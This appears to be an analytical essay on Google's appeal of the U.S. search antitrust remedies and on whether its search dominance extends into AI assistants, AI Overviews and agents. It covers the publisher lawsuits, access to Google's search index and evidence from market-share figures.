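Google wants the appeals court to overturn the entire judgment. It mainly argues that it won the defaults fairly. It says Apple and Mozilla chose to build browsers with a single default search engine, and that it offered them the best product and the most money. Google says there is no evidence that either would have chosen a rival without the disputed agreements. It also points to Windows computers, where Microsoft's Edge browser comes installed with Bing as the default and Google still handles 80% of searches. In October the company told the court that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

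The history of the Apple deal makes this account less convincing. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that Google began paying for exclusivity in 2005, after it grew concerned that Yahoo might replace it. In 2009 and 2012 Apple asked for the option of using other defaults while still receiving a share of Google's revenue, and Google refused. The department also asks why Google spent so much on defaults if rivals had no chance of winning them. Even the Windows example partly helps the government, because Mehta found that the extra searches from Edge had helped Microsoft improve Bing until it was nearly as good as Google on desktop computers.

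Google's second argument is that Mehta had no basis for making it share data with rivals, because he never found that they would have done better without the contracts. It says the sharing would probably create a false kind of competition, in which other companies copy Google instead of innovating. The government replies that the law doesn't require a court to reconstruct a market that never existed. The same appeals court wrote in its 2001 Microsoft decision that nobody could do this with confidence. The government adds that Google has not claimed that Mehta clearly erred in his findings on how the contracts held rivals back.

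Google's most specific objection is to the inclusion of AI companies. It argues that products such as ChatGPT did not exist during the period covered by the case, were not part of the market Google monopolized, and are succeeding without help. But the government has a good precedent. In 2004 the appeals court upheld an order requiring Microsoft to disclose technical information to makers of server operating systems, even though withholding it had played no part in the violation. Google had also accepted that the ban on exclusive contracts should cover Gemini.

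Google can accept a ban on exclusive deals for AI and still object to sharing data with AI companies, though. The ban does little harm if the AI market is already competitive, because Google can still compete for every placement. Requiring Google to give data to a company as successful as OpenAI needs more justification, and whether it is justified depends partly on how much AI companies still need Google's index.

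Google's appeal has plenty of support. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, filed a brief for reversal, as did fifteen scholars in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Law & Economics Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026). Apple, Mozilla, Samsung and Motorola also filed briefs. The payment ban could cost them money, which is probably the most serious practical objection to it. The government answers that a monopolist's partners often benefit from payments that hold back competition, and that Congress did not mean to protect those benefits.

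### The timetable

Mehta's remedies took effect on February 3, 2026, but as of late May Google had not been required to hand over any data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). The five-member committee overseeing the data sharing had not yet settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the test for which companies qualify. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that in October Google complained to the district court that enforcers were demanding measures beyond those Mehta had ordered.

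That month the two sides also asked the appeals court to give the case priority, with oral argument as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Argument had still not been scheduled when the government filed its final brief on October 21, according to the brief's cover. As of December 5, 2026, the court does not appear to have announced a date.

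## Whether search dominance carries over into AI assistants and AI Overviews

Judge Mehta refused the harsher remedies partly because he expected AI companies to compete with Google in search. The Open Markets Institute instead expects Google to use its power in search to dominate AI. When the institute announced its amicus brief in August 2026, it called search "the foundation for Google's next generation of AI products", and Tara Pincock warned that Google's search monopoly could become an AI monopoly. Brennan had made much the same prediction the day after Mehta's remedies decision.

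### What Open Markets claims

Lynn's own version of the argument is older and covers more than search. In the Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (November 2023), he, Max von Thun and Karina Montoya argued that a handful of large technology companies had already positioned themselves to control AI by exploiting their existing monopolies and co-opting other companies. They wanted governments to separate cloud computing from the largest platforms, regulate it as a public utility, and block or reverse the giants' AI investments. Price (2023), in *Allowing big tech to monopolize AI is risky business*, listed the five giants as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. She summarised the mechanism as control of "upstream" infrastructure, which lets a company spot possible rivals early and suppress them.

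Lynn's colleagues have since applied the argument to AI agents, assistants that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking a table. The Open Markets Institute published a report on them, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, in November 2026. Colville (2026) explains the report's reasoning in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. If people do most things online through one agent, the company behind it can charge merchants high commissions, favour advertisers and select the news its users see. Users can punish such behaviour by leaving if it is easy to switch agents. Colville fears that it will not be, because Google, Meta and Microsoft can connect their agents to products people already depend on. He lists 29 such products for Google, including Gmail, Maps and Android.

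That inventory shows how many opportunities Google has but doesn't measure their effect. Most of the 29 products are not search products, so a remedy confined to search would leave many of them untouched. Sally Hubbard, a senior fellow at the Open Markets Institute, raised a different concern in the institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, asking how a customer could know that an agent buying an airline ticket was not taking a cut. Because an agent could take a cut even in a competitive market, she wanted the law to give agents duties of loyalty like those of a lawyer or an estate agent.

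### Placement

Google could put AI Overviews above the results of searches people were already making, while OpenAI had to persuade people to try ChatGPT. The most detailed account of this advantage comes from Ramzanali and Thayer, a former White House technology official and a Washington lawyer, who filed their own amicus brief on August 4, 2026. Using data from the web analytics company Similarweb, they estimate that AI Overviews appeared on more than 43% of Google searches in May 2026. PPC Land, an advertising trade site, notes that another company, Adthena, found them on only 18% of US searches in June, and nobody has published an explanation for the gap.

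Even the lower figure means a huge audience. But people who see an AI Overview have not chosen Google's AI over a rival's, and many may scroll past it. Deliberate use of Google's AI would be better evidence that its search dominance carries over. A user can turn an AI Overview into a conversation, and Similarweb estimated 279 million visits in May to AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search.

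According to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, Google lets only Gemini use the gesture that summons an assistant on Android phones, read what is on the screen, and act inside other apps. A person can install ChatGPT on the same phone, but it cannot do as much there. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 such features to rival AI services. Von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute's European branch, welcomed the order in a statement from the institute and called Google "a monopoly machine". Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*, also supports opening these features, but warns that an assistant able to read email and send replies needs clear limits, whoever makes it.

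Bruegel (2026) warns that the market could tip, with one company getting so far ahead that the others cannot catch up. That risk depends on AI assistants improving with use, as search engines do. This effect is probably weaker for assistants, because a conversation is harder to learn from than a click on a search result, which is direct evidence about that result. Much of a model's quality also comes from research and computing power. Anthropic became one of the three leading sellers of AI models without owning a search engine or a phone operating system.

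Google's agreement with Apple is the most disputed example of placement. On January 12, 2026, four months after Mehta allowed Google to keep paying to be Safari's default search engine, the two companies announced that Gemini would power Apple's Siri. Ramzanali and Thayer say Google is using the "same tactic" as in the search deal by buying distribution before its rivals can.

Google's Gemini deal with Apple is only loosely comparable to its Safari deal, because Apple seems to be the one paying. Google pays Apple roughly $20 billion a year to be the default search engine in Safari, but Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for Gemini. That looks more like a supplier winning a contract. Apple had also built ChatGPT into Siri in 2024, before it turned to Gemini. The search payments may still have given Google an edge in the negotiations,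 though nobody has shown that they did. Google's longer-term gain depends largely on whether it learns anything from what people ask Siri.

### Publishers' content

Websites can use a setting called Google-Extended to stop Google from using their pages to train the models behind the Gemini app and Vertex AI, or to ground those products' answers. The setting does not cover AI Overviews, which Google treats as part of Search. When Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in September 2025, a publisher could avoid AI Overviews only by also limiting its previews in ordinary results, or by leaving Google Search. Penske alleged that Google trained its search AI even on the work of publishers who had opted out of AI training.

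AI Overviews reduce the number of readers websites get. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 people using Chrome on desktop computers, in which clicks on unpaid links fell by 39.8% when an AI Overview appeared. Clicks on ads did not change. An earlier study by the marketing software company Ahrefs linked AI Overviews to a 58% fall in the click-through rate of top-ranked pages, but it only measured a correlation, so the experiment is better evidence.

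Harm to publishers gives Google an advantage over other AI companies only if Google can get content that they cannot, or get it for less. There is good reason to think it does. In a lawsuit against Google, the Mississippi publisher Emmerich Newspapers said that DuckDuckGo, its second-largest source of search traffic after Google, supplied only 0.17% of that traffic. Emmerich could therefore block DuckDuckGo and lose almost no search traffic, whereas if it blocked Google it would lose nearly all of it. OpenAI, which sends publishers far fewer readers than Google does, has paid several of them for licences.

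### The lawsuits Mehta dismissed

Emmerich and the Helena World Chronicle, a small Arkansas publisher, brought the first of three publishers' cases that Mehta dismissed in 2026. He summarised their main allegation in *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia) as Google using its power over search traffic to make publishers supply news without pay. He dismissed the case on March 20 without making a finding about what Google had done, because at that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would be a violation. PPC Land's *Judge dismisses newspaper publishers antitrust case against Google* gives his reasons for rejecting each claim.

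| What the publishers alleged | Why Mehta dismissed it |
|---|---|
| Google illegally monopolized search | The publishers suffered their losses in a different market, online news |
| Google monopolized online news | Their 66% market share counted every visit to Google and YouTube, whatever its purpose |
| Google tied AI Overviews to search | AI Overviews are part of Search, and publishers do not buy them |
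| Google's purchases of Android, YouTube and DeepMind reduced competition | The publishers sued years too late and were not participants in the search market |
| Google and Apple agreed not to compete in search | The publishers were not participants in that market |

The first reason matters most for future cases. A private company can sue under antitrust law only if it was harmed in the market where competition suffered. The publishers said they were part of the search market because they supplied content to Google and bought search traffic from it. Mehta replied that traffic could not be both what they bought from Google and what they received for their content. In his view, they simply put their pages on the open internet and hoped people would click. He accepted that their losses "may very well be" the result of weakened competition in search, according to the Courier-Herald's *Publishers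 lose Google case, for now*.

Penske's lawyers had better material to work with because they could build on Mehta's findings about Google, as could Chegg, an education company that sued over traffic it had lost to AI Overviews. Penske offered three theories, according to PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain*. One was coercive reciprocal dealing, meaning Google forced Penske to hand over content for AI in return for search traffic. The others were that Google was maintaining its monopoly and unlawfully tying products together.

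Mehta dismissed both cases on September 30, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). According to Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, the publishers had relied on an "expectation" about how Google would treat them, not on an agreement with the company. Campbell (2026), in *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic*, concluded that neither company had made a compelling case that Google was leveraging its search monopoly. As in March, Mehta recognised that publishers had been harmed (Montti, 2026, *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*).

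These rulings are a serious setback for publishers who hoped antitrust law would get them paid, but they leave largely open whether Google can extend its power into AI. In a footnote to the March decision, Mehta wrote that "Gemini may very well be a separate product" from search, since Google launched it to compete with ChatGPT. A claim that Google ties Gemini to search could therefore still succeed, although a rival AI company or the government would have a better chance than publishers, who don't buy Gemini. The rulings also don't settle whether Google's use of articles infringes copyright.

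### The search index

OpenAI asked Google in 2024 for access to its search results so that ChatGPT could ground its answers in them, but Google refused. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the refusal at the remedies trial in April 2025 and said OpenAI was still years away from its goal of answering 80% of queries with its own search technology. Google already sold a limited grounding service to its cloud customers, so it probably refused because it did not want to help a competitor.

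Google's refusal to supply OpenAI with search results is the most direct connection between the search monopoly and AI. Because Google's contracts held back other search engines, AI companies that need one now have fewer good suppliers. But it is hard to say how much the refusal hurt OpenAI, because ChatGPT kept growing with other sources of search results and needs search for only some of its answers. Testing the same model with Google's index and with the alternatives would show how much quality OpenAI lost, especially on questions about recent or obscure topics.

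Mehta's data-sharing order addresses this problem more directly than it does the others, because it covers AI companies. The European Commission has also ordered Google to share search data with competitors. If the appeals court upholds Mehta's order and the licence terms are usable, this advantage should shrink.

### Money and computing power

Ramzanali and Thayer argue that the search monopoly paid for Google's AI. In 2013 Google spent $44 million on DNNresearch, a start-up founded by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, and in 2014 it bought the AI laboratory DeepMind for $650 million. Google also built its own AI chips and a cloud business that now has about 15% of worldwide cloud revenue. Its parent company took in $109.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

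Google's search profits certainly helped it in AI, but nobody has calculated how much of them came from illegal conduct. Its research spending also helped its competitors. In 2017 eight Google employees published the transformer, a design that OpenAI then used to build ChatGPT. Stan (2026) reported in *Google dominance is cracking in the AI era* that one of the eight, Noam Shazeer, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026.

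Google also profits from its rivals. It is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells it computing power. OpenAI has begun renting Google's computers too. Ramzanali and Thayer conclude that "Google wins either way". That may be true financially, but sharing in Anthropic's profits does not let Google decide what Anthropic charges or builds.

These arrangements fit well with the 2023 report, in which Lynn and his co-authors warned that the giants would gain control of AI through investments and partnerships as well as their own products. They were right that new AI companies would need the giants' money and computers, but less right about control, since OpenAI and Anthropic have become strong competitors to the companies that finance them.

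### An advantage is not yet a monopoly

ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in early August 2026, and Google announced the same figure for Gemini five days later. Google still handled about 90% of searches that year, so OpenAI's reaching a billion first suggests that dominance in search does not easily carry over to AI assistants. ChatGPT had some help from its place in Apple's devices, but it had none of Google's own defaults.

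Google's position is even weaker among software developers, who have no default model and must choose one for their products. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Google received 21% of the revenue from selling developers access to AI models, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together received 88%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some caution. France's competition authority found a similar concentration in AI agents, with the same three companies holding more than 84% of the sector, according to Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026).

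That is a concentrated market, but no single company controls it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that companies had repeatedly contested the lead in AI models and that prices had fallen, although it still saw real risks to competition. Pincock's "AI monopoly" is therefore a prediction, and the evidence so far supports only the weaker claim that search gives Google an advantage.

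Gemini may also have grown because it got better. In late November 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. Ramzanali and Thayer concede that in many ways this is how competition should work. Placement alone has not been enough for Microsoft, which can promote its Copilot assistant through Windows, Word and 16 other products on Colville's list but is not among the three companies that dominate the French figures.

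Monthly user totals cannot show whether people use Gemini for its placement or its quality, because someone who opens it once by accident counts as much as someone who uses it every day. Comparing similar people on Android phones and iPhones would be more useful, as would checking whether Gemini's use jumps after a new model or after a new deal to preload it. Researchers could also pay people to use a different assistant for a month and count how many go back. If most stayed with the new one, habit and placement would explain much of Gemini's position.

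The European order may provide the best test, because once Google opens those 11 Android features, researchers can compare Gemini's share in Europe with its share in countries where Google keeps them closed. If its share clearly falls only in Europe, that would support Open Markets' argument. Little change would suggest that people prefer Gemini or do not care enough to switch.

The institute has a good argument against waiting for that evidence. Google began paying Apple for exclusivity in search in 2005, and no American court ruled against the arrangement until 2024.
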